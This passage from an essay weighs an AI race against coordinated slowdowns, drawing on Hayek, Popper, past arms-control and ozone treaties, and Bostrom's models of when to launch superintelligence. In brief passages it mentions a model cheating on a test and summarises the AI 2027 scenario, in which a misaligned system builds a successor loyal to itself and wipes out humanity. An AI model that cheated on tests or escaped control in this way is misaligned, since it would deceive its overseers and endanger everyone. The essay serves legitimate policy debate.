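*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues more broadly that the conditions that help a society understand a risk often conflict with those that help control it. Wide use reveals a technology's harms, for example, but it also creates companies, workers and customers who will resist change.

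Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He recommended keeping several options open, preferring technologies that still work reasonably well when people make mistakes, and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Genus and Stirling explain that many small units of production leave more options than a few large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. They add that people may avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions, even when they know little about the technology in question.

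This advice doesn't clearly favour either competition or deliberate steering in AI. A single joint project would commit all the most advanced work to one approach. But a race in which every company builds enormous data centres for much the same kind of system also leaves few alternatives. Either way, a hospital or an army that could still function without its AI systems would find it easier to change course.

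Planners' early ignorance is also different with AI because they can name the danger in advance, but can't yet measure it or tell which system will be the first to pose it. In 1951, decades before anyone could build a thinking machine, Alan Turing suggested that such machines might eventually take control.

### What planners cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners lack much of the knowledge an economy needs because it consists of temporary local facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. This knowledge is spread among many people, who can't convey it to a planner through statistics because statistics lump together things that differ in quality or location.

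Prices let people act on such facts without anyone having to collect them in one place. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why it rose. Hayek described competition as planning by many separate people, and asked whether they or a central authority would make fuller use of what each person knows.

A ministry that tried to decide what AI should be used for would face this problem because it couldn't know what every school and factory needs. A limit on the most dangerous systems would leave those decisions to companies and their customers. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody must then choose the experts. The knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help a terrorist make a virus is closer to scientific knowledge than to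 the shipper's knowledge of half-empty vessels.

The price of tin rises because buyers have to pay for the tin they want. But no price rises when a company's haste slightly increases everyone's risk of disaster, so the market doesn't account for that added risk. Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance is partly an attempt to put a price on it.

But knowledge of the risks is scattered too. An engineer who has watched a model cheat on a test may know something important that a regulator couldn't learn from figures on computing power. Hayek thought decisions that depend on local knowledge should go to the "man on the spot". Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators access similar to employees' would let people acting for the public gain some of that knowledge, though a few evaluators would still see only part of what the staff see.

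### Small reforms that people can undo

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of society, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, because knowledge changes what people do and we can't know today what we will discover tomorrow, or we would have discovered it already. This is a good reason to distrust a detailed plan for reaching safe superintelligence by a certain year, but a weaker objection to a limit that people revise as they learn.

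Popper contrasted two kinds of reform. Utopian engineers try to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Their changes have so many effects at once that nobody can tell which change caused which effect, so the planners end up improvising. They also need a lot of power, and if they silence their critics, they lose the information that would reveal their mistakes. Piecemeal engineers change one institution at a time to deal with a specific problem, such as poverty or disease, then watch the results and adjust.

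By this standard, a permanent world authority over technology looks utopian. So does a rush to superintelligence, which could transform every institution at once, even without a blueprint. Ord doesn't think trial and error can deal with existential risks, because people must survive their mistakes to learn from them. A modest limit on the speed of development fits Popper's advice better than a world authority or a rush to superintelligence, as long as governments can lift the limit and it doesn't quietly become permanent.

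It may be hard to tell in advance whether a reform is piecemeal or utopian. When Popper wrote his most famous attacks on utopian planning in the 1940s, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. He later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism.

### One mistake imposed on a whole country

The worst result of central planning was the famine that accompanied the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese government's attempt to industrialise rapidly from 1958. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died from 1959 to 1961, most of them in the countryside. The countryside had enough food, but it was in the wrong places. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, estimate that after the government had taken its share, rural areas kept almost three times as much food as they needed to avoid mass starvation.

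The government decided in advance how much grain to take from each region, using targets based on earlier harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions. It could not easily adjust the amounts when harvests fell. The following example uses invented numbers, in kilograms of grain per person, to show what could happen if harvests everywhere were a quarter smaller than expected.

| | Productive region | Poorer region |
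|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 300 |
| Amount the government takes | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 300 | 225 |
| Amount left to eat | 150 | 175 |

If everyone needs 160 kilograms and the regions have equal populations, there is just enough food overall, yet people starve in the region that grew more. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in the records, where death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, but only during the famine. They calculate that the rigid system for taking grain explains 32 to 43% of the deaths, leaving the rest to other causes, including political radicalism and the policies of the Great Leap itself.

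People could do little to correct the mistake themselves, because the government had banned private grain stores and private trade and stopped peasants from leaving. The government later blamed the disaster on local leaders, who it said had exaggerated their harvests.

A limit on training the largest AI systems would be a much narrower intervention. It would not take anyone's food or stop people from using the AI they already have. If the limit were too strict, the main result would be delay. Delay can also be deadly if it holds up a medical treatment, but people would have more time to notice the mistake and more ways to cope with it.

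The rigidity carries over better. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26 run two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and would have nothing to report. A regulator who kept the old number would be relying on out-of-date figures, much as the Chinese government did. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

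A worldwide rule also removes the chance to compare different approaches. If every developer had to use the same safety method and it had a hidden flaw, every system would share that flaw, and no country would have results from another method that could reveal it. Rules that set a safety standard but let developers choose how to meet it would reduce this danger. Competition doesn't guarantee variety either. CFCs spread across the world without any planner, and AI companies readily copy each other's methods.

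### Whether competition decides anyway

Even planners who knew the right course might be unable to follow it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that under some conditions, competition determines which technologies people use, whatever they intend. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most scholars use the term to dismiss other people's claims, because inventors, customers and politicians plainly influence technology. Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales.

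He proposes a mechanism like natural selection among societies. Societies try many combinations of tools and institutions, and some of these bring wealth or military power. Other societies copy those combinations or lose ground to the societies that have them. A country may be free to reject a new weapon this year, but if the weapon is useful enough, the country's neighbours will eventually either conquer it or force it to adopt the weapon. Over a century, the weapon therefore spreads as though nobody had a choice.

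Competition pushes rivals to adopt a technology only if they can threaten each other and the technology gives its users a substantial advantage. Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the late sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns then united the country and restricted contact with foreigners, which removed the threat from rivals. Gun-making declined for two centuries, although historians disagree about how far. After American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, Japan soon rearmed with modern weapons.

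A study summarised on the website PoliSciData gives the idea some statistical support. It found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more evenly among states, and that changes in the distribution of power come before changes in the speed of adoption. But major shifts in world power are rare, so even a long historical record contains few independent tests. The finding is also about adopting technologies, which is different from inventing dangerous ones.

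If Dafoe is right, restraint by one country will usually fail when a technology is valuable, but a rule that binds every serious rival can work by changing which choices give a competitor an advantage. Restraint should work best where cheating brings little advantage or others can quickly detect it. Four well-known attempts at restraint provide a rough test of this prediction.

### Four attempts at restraint

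| Attempt | Who took part | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Biologists, then research funders | Laboratory committees and conditions on grants | Wide compliance, and looser rules as fears faded |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Most countries | No inspections | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| US–Soviet nuclear treaties, from 1972 | The two superpowers | Satellites, later also inspections | Far fewer weapons, but continuing danger |
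| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Eventually every country | National reports and measurements of the air | An almost complete phase-out |

In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms), such as adding genes from tumour viruses to bacteria. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

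As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. They formed a small community, depended on public money and expected to publish their results, so anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble benefiting from it. The episode shows that scientists can hold back when they know little about a risk, as in the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma. We can't conclude that they prevented a disaster, because the experiments turned out much safer than many had feared.

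The AI employees who signed the July 2026 statement resemble the biologists of 1974, but they work for companies that are racing each other. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it will be too late for this kind of agreement.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after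 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. In a stag hunt, each side needs evidence that the other is holding back. Without inspections, this treaty gave neither side a way to tell restraint from successful concealment.

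AI research is partly hard to monitor, because algorithms are easy to hide and a copied model fits on a few hard drives. The largest training runs are easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax, since they need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But they become harder to find whenever developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips and less electricity.

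Planners had more to count when they tried to control nuclear weapons. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers and used satellites to check each other's compliance. A 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles and let inspectors watch both sides destroy 2,692 of them. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with international inspections of civilian nuclear sites, probably helped limit the number of nuclear powers. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 by 1975, but there are still only nine.

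These agreements reduced the number of weapons without removing the danger. In 1979, a training program made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. By some accounts, the Soviet submarine officer Vasily Arkhipov prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. Rivalry had created the arsenals and kept them on alert, so these cases count against competition. They also suggest that the absence of nuclear war is poor evidence that arms control works well.

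The nuclear treaties came when each superpower could already destroy the other several times over and a few extra missiles brought little advantage. AI companies and governments, by contrast, may expect a short lead to be decisive. Inspectors can also count missiles much more easily than measure what an AI system can do. Limits can lapse too, as they did in February 2026 when the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired.

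### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success. Countries adopted it in 1987, and it took effect in 1989 (C2ES, *The Montreal Protocol*). According to the United Nations Environment Programme, the treaty has 198 parties, controls nearly 100 substances and has led countries to phase out 99% of ozone-depleting substances.

At first, the treaty only required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments strengthened it as the evidence improved and companies found substitutes. Poorer countries had more time to comply and, from 1990, money from a shared fund. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty made staying out less attractive. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) says that continuous monitoring of the ozone layer has helped governments judge the treaty and adjust it.

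Monitoring also made it possible to detect cheating without entering a factory. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action.

Even so, the ozone layer is recovering slowly. Popular Science's *Earth’s ozone layer should fully recover over the next 40 years* reports that, under the policies in place at the time of a 2022 scientific assessment, ozone over the Antarctic would return to its earlier level by about 2066, nearly eighty years after the treaty. The International Ozone Commission notes that some gases factories are still allowed to use as raw materials are escaping in larger amounts than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these emissions,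 together with space debris, could postpone recovery by up to a decade.

The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in ten years, at 10.5 million square miles, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The US weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) attributes this year's greater ozone loss to the weather and says long-term recovery is still on track. It takes years of measurements to tell whether a treaty is failing or the weather was bad for a year, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

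An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's gradual tightening, help for poorer members and independent checks, but it would lack the two features that probably mattered most. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals that did the same job, while nobody knows how to build a safe substitute that is as useful as the most powerful AI. The ozone layer also thinned slowly enough for governments to correct a weak first treaty, whereas a sudden loss of control over AI would not leave them that time.

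The four cases broadly fit Dafoe's argument. Restraint lasted where states lost little by it or could check on their rivals, and it failed where a state saw a military advantage and could hide what it was doing. No great power gave up a technology it considered decisive because of these agreements. Four famous cases can't establish a general law, but they suggest that the success of an AI agreement would depend less on how sincerely governments signed it than on whether the others could detect a violation in time to respond.

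### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, can change the order in which inventions arrive without changing the total amount of innovation. If a dangerous technology and a defence against it will both eventually exist, people are safer getting the defence first.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new weapon will appear in 2040 and a reliable defence in 2045, and that the weapon carries a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until the defence arrives. The total risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If extra funding brings the defence forward to 2042, the risk falls to about 4%, even though the same two technologies are invented.

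One government or charity can pay for such work without anyone else's agreement, and rivals have little reason to object to a better vaccine. In 2020, the American government promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, so companies could start making them earlier. Such funding avoids much of the problem Dafoe describes, because no competitor has to give up an advantage. Delaying the dangerous technology is harder because rivals must also hold back.

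The main objection is that people often can't separate protective research from dangerous research. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the example of someone who funds detailed brain research because they want the first advanced machine minds to be uploads, which would share human values. That research might first teach engineers enough to build a brain-like AI that shared none of those values. Something similar may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI system to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed the method partly for alignment, but it then helped turn language models into popular products, which intensified the race. Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that it sped up AI development only modestly and that the research was still worthwhile.

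Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and prefers those that work without a central authority. His examples include better air filtering, which would slow the spread of both ordinary and engineered viruses. A city with clean indoor air would be less vulnerable to someone who had the recipe for a virus, and so would have less need for the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.

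But defence may not keep up with attack. Clean air doesn't protect people from a nuclear bomb, and nobody knows what would protect them from a hostile superintelligence. Defenders also have to guard against many kinds of attack, when only one needs to succeed. Decentralisation may make this worse by giving attackers the same tools as everyone else.

Buterin acknowledged in January 2025 that d/acc might be too slow if superintelligence arrived soon. As a last resort, he suggested being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Chips used for large-scale AI would keep running only if several international bodies approved them each week, and the approval would cover either all the chips or none. This would stop the bodies from singling out one country or company, but if they wrongly withheld approval, they would shut down all the chips at once.

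## Stagnation and the cost of delay

Shutting down most of the world's AI chips for a year or two would also delay the benefits AI would have brought in that time. Critics of steering say that people would die during such delays whom advanced AI could have saved. They also fear that a society that stopped AI might never restart it, and so would avoid catastrophe but stagnate.

### What waiting means for people alive today

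People who want to halt superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by not playing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill them before long. About 62 million people die every year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

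He starts with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, everyone would face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. They would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy as long as

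(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The choice between now and never is also unusual. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban with no end date, seem to want superintelligence eventually.

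The more useful question is how long to wait if safety work keeps reducing the risk. In Bostrom's next model, people should wait while another year of safety work prevents more deaths at launch than the year's ordinary deaths cost. His formula implies that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate today (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best moment comes when it reaches about 19%. Another year would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting would no longer gain anything.

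The formula gives these delays for different starting risks and rates of progress:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay can be worthwhile when progress in reducing risk is moderate, but it is unnecessary when progress is very fast and usually pointless when progress is very slow. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, launching immediately gives people 700 more years on average, while waiting 9.4 years gives them 910. The same assumptions that make a 97% risk acceptable when the only alternative is never launching can therefore support waiting nearly a decade when it is possible to launch later.

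Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, but it can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Aversion to risk lengthens the best delay somewhat. Letting the pace of safety work vary changes the results most. Before anyone can build the dangerous system, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress at that point, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns.

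In this version, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Speeding up the early stage is sometimes worthwhile because the productive stage then begins sooner. He also finds that decision-makers do better if they base the length of the pause on test results rather than fix a date in advance.

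Open rivalry would make development fast but probably wouldn't produce the pause. A company far ahead of its competitors could stop until they caught up, and Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself. But he also says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A pause of a year or two would therefore require rivals to stop together. Bostrom draws no policy conclusion from his models, but the plan that does best in them would need some steering at the most dangerous moment.

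It may also be hard to stop at exactly that moment. *ai pause the case for asap* argues that slowing down takes time, during which the danger keeps growing, and that one successful pause would make a later one more likely. Bostrom worries that an early pause would instead look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Biology offers a little support for the idea that one pause makes another more likely. The pause on recombinant DNA experiments came to look overcautious, yet flu researchers still agreed to pause some of their work in 2012.

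### People the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this is a strange omission for a philosopher known for stressing how many people might live in the future. Bostrom is open about the restriction, but Häggström thinks he is still responsible for choosing to publish this part first, when policymakers might act on it.

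Counting future people can justify a much longer delay. Suppose the aim is for humanity to survive, and all dangers apart from AI carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. The deaths of 2.5% of people each year are then no reason to hurry, because new generations replace them. If the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, it is best to wait until it is just under 1%, rather than 19% as in the earlier model. Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years.

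Häggström also expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. The acceptable risk depends on how much someone values a very long life. Someone who thinks 1,400 more years would be only twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of up to 50%, and someone who thinks it only a tenth better should accept no more than 9%. Bostrom allows for such preferences, but the degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics would lower the 97% limit only to about 93%.

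The remaining objection is about consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone, to approve superintelligence before anyone builds it. A vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies, but it wouldn't remove the conflict Bostrom describes between groups. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. A majority in good health could vote for a delay that most of them would survive, against the interests of those who might not.

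The number of deaths also depends on what a pause covers. Bostrom's main models assume that death rates stay the same until superintelligence arrives. But he says that if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because no more people would die during the wait than in ten years at today's death rates. A rule that stopped the largest training runs but let researchers use existing AI to develop drugs would lead to fewer deaths than a complete halt.

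### Getting through the dangerous period faster

People who care mainly about humanity's survival may also have a reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* describes a period when the world is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten that period. If the world faces a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year and takes 50 years to develop reliable protection, the total risk is 22%. If it takes 25 years and the yearly risk stays the same, the total is 12%.

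Growth also makes people willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety. Suppose that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, and that life is only just worth living at an income of 1. Giving up a tenth of one's income then reduces wellbeing by about 0.105 at any income. But staying alive is worth 1.4 to someone with an income of 4, and 3.7 to someone with an income of 40. The poorer person would therefore give up a tenth of their income only to avoid a risk of death above 7.6%, and the richer person to avoid one above 2.9%. If a whole society behaves like this, danger first rises as technology advances and then falls as people spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have drawn for pollution.

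The second part of the argument assumes that somebody chooses safety spending with everyone's interests in mind. In Gan's model, each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it could become very rich and still spend too little on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore make a good case for growth combined with sensible policy, but a weaker one for letting rivals compete without it.

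The first part works for state risk, which accumulates over time, but not for step risk, which comes with each advance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching a new AI system carries a 10% step risk, that a year of safety work would reduce this to 8%, and that other dangers carry a state risk of 0.2% a year. Delaying the launch by a year would then lower the total risk from 10% to 8.2% (1 − 0.998 × 0.92).

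Now suppose that safety researchers can make little progress without the new system, so five years of work reduces the step risk only to 9.5%. Suppose also that AI already in use makes it easier to engineer pandemics, creating a state risk of 0.5% a year. The total risk after five years is then 1 − 0.995⁵ × 0.905, or 11.7%, which is 1.7 points higher than without the delay. Governments could reduce this total by restricting dangerous uses of existing AI during the delay.

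Delay can also lead to a larger jump in capabilities later. If a rule stops training runs but chips and algorithms keep improving, developers may advance suddenly when the rule ends, after people have had less practice with intermediate systems. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could backfire. The problem would be smaller if the pause also covered research on algorithms, or if governments ended it gradually.

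### Whether a pause would end

The blogger wolajacy argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (late November 2026) that trying to pause AI now would probably mean losing superintelligence altogether. In this view, progress depends on better chips and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum, so investors who lost confidence during a pause might not come back, leaving only the slow improvement in chips. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

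But these premises support a long delay better than a permanent one. If investment fell by 90% and never recovered, but the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, developers would be back to their original computing power in a little over eight years. Even a 99% fall would set them back less than 17 years. Someone who accepted Bostrom's first calculation would still consider an eight-year delay a terrible loss, since about 500 million people die in that time, but it would not be stagnation.

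A few weeks earlier, *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) had argued that AI, if stopped, is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it forever. Grace compares those who worry about such a long stop to a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. Grace also thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

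Most past pauses in biology ended. The recombinant DNA pause lasted less than a year. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 that lasted about a year. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that pause in 2017. These pauses often lasted longer than planned, but researchers wanted to resume the work and had specific safety questions to settle first.

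*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable human genes, which may never end. Many people have moral objections to these practices that safety research can't remove, and few people lose much by going without them. AI has far more customers and investors who would press for a restart. But if people came to see superintelligence as morally wrong, that pressure might not be enough to end a pause. Bostrom likewise thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a popular movement that stigmatises the whole idea.

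He also explains how leaders might postpone superintelligence forever without deciding to, just as someone at the edge of a cold lake may keep putting off the first plunge while intending to swim. Each generation of leaders may put it off if they are healthy enough to wait another decade. Competition would probably prevent this, because somebody would go ahead. The danger is greater if a single world authority can decide when the pause ends.

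Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 12% but may turn into permanent stagnation. If stagnation is as bad as catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of stagnation is below about 9%. If stagnation is half as bad, the limit is 21%. So Grace's case for a pause allows some chance that the pause never ends, but it requires that chance to be fairly low, or stagnation to be much less bad than catastrophe.

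A pause can be designed to be easier to end. An agreement between governments could expire on a fixed date unless they renewed it, or it could list in advance the tests that developers must pass before they resume. A pause by one company could be easier to end than such an agreement. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version in which a leading lab stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its example doesn't persuade others to pause. The lab would still have customers and income, so its investors would have less reason to leave. But Irving warns that the lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

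### The example of nuclear power

Those who fear a permanent halt often point to nuclear power. In the United States, utilities ordered reactors rapidly until the early 1970s. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. Licensing resumed, but the industry never returned to its earlier growth. The regulator did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012, and the first two it approved, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up years late and far over budget.

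Restricting nuclear power probably caused deaths. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mainly through air pollution. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that replacing German nuclear power, largely with coal, led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year. A policy adopted for safety can be more dangerous than the technology it restricts.

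Whether regulation stopped nuclear power is disputed. American orders had collapsed by the mid-1970s, several years before the Three Mile Island accident, when electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and high interest rates made reactors expensive to build. Critics of regulation reply that changing safety rules added to the expense by forcing builders to redesign reactors halfway through construction. Both explanations are probably partly right, and they are hard to separate using one country's history.

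The halt was also far from worldwide. France built dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s and still gets about two thirds of its electricity from them, and China is now building more than any other country. Countries could choose differently because no global rule stopped them. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would lack this safeguard. But countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead. If advanced AI had no substitute, the pressure to lift the ban would be stronger.

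Nuclear power shows that a technology can stall for decades in rich countries after an accident, even when its benefits exceed its dangers. An accident caused by haste could stall AI as easily as an overcautious regulator could.

### How long stagnation could last

Progress could also stop without a ban. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns that economic growth could end because new ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping computer chips improving at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The world has so far responded by training more researchers, but it can't do this indefinitely if populations shrink. Birth rates in many countries are already too low to replace the current generation.

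MacAskill thinks a long stagnation would be dangerous. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay where they are. A world stuck with 1920s technology, for example, would have had to keep burning fossil fuels, without solar panels or nuclear reactors to replace them.

AI that can do research would do the work of the missing researchers, so a permanent ban on it could remove the most likely way out of this kind of stagnation. A temporary pause would mostly delay it. MacAskill also notes that one society returning to sustained growth would be enough to end a global stagnation, which makes the variety of countries and cultures valuable. This is a reason to prefer narrow rules on dangerous systems to a world authority that could hold back science everywhere.

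### When competition causes the halt

Unrestricted competition could itself lead to stagnation, because companies in a hurry can discredit or destroy their own technology. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Federal inspectors found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and the head of the university's gene therapy institute had a financial stake in a company that hoped to profit from the work. Regulators halted the institute's trials, many investors lost interest, and the field took years to recover. The United States approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017. The case shows how an accident in one trial can set back researchers who had nothing to do with it, though it can't show that commercial pressure caused the death.

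The AI boom may also be less secure than wolajacy supposes. The economist Paul Krugman's *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (2026) predicts that many of the planned data centres will be delayed or cancelled even without an agreement to pause. Companies increasingly have to borrow to build them, lenders doubt that profits will justify the expense, and the public is hostile. If Krugman is right, competition is already producing the loss of momentum that wolajacy fears from a pause, and a race that frightened the public further could make it worse. Wolajacy's comparison would also be harder to judge, because rapid investment may not last many more years even without a pause.

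War could do more lasting damage. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there could stop much of AI development for years. A race for superintelligence would give governments more reason to fight over Taiwan's chip factories, or to attack a rival's data centres before the rival gained a decisive lead. A nuclear war could set back the whole economy. MacAskill thinks survivors would probably rebuild industrial society, but that rebuilding would be harder if earlier generations had burned most of the easily reached coal.

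Some people who want AI to succeed therefore support a slower pace. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reports a Wall Street veteran's view that limits are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". An investor may worry more about a market crash than about human extinction, but the reasoning is similar. Amodei, who has called for pacing, also wrote the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Häggström describes as a vision of a century's scientific progress in a decade.

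Even someone who cared only about getting the benefits of AI soon could accept some delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race has a 20% chance of causing an accident that sets AI back by 30 years. The expected setback is six years. If a two-year pause halved the chance of the accident, the expected setback would fall to three years. Including the pause, the total expected delay would be five years, so the benefits would arrive a year sooner on average. If the pause reduced the chance only to 15%, the total would be six and a half years, and racing would be half a year faster on average.

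## How accounts of AI risk compare a race with coordination

Most people who write about AI risk don't give the probabilities needed to compare a race with coordination. They offer a story or an argument about where a race would lead and what coordination would change. A few have given numbers for both, though some of those numbers were first meant as illustrations.

### Scenarios of a race and a slowdown

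The best-known story is AI 2027, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with Alexander and three others in 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its AI research while a Chinese rival follows a few months behind. In late 2027, researchers find signs that the company's newest system is misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

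In one ending, the committee keeps using the system because it fears China. The system builds a successor loyal to itself, and a few years later the machines wipe out humanity. In the other ending, the committee withdraws the system and brings in outside researchers to help build safer ones. Humanity survives, but the few people on the committee end up controlling a superintelligence.

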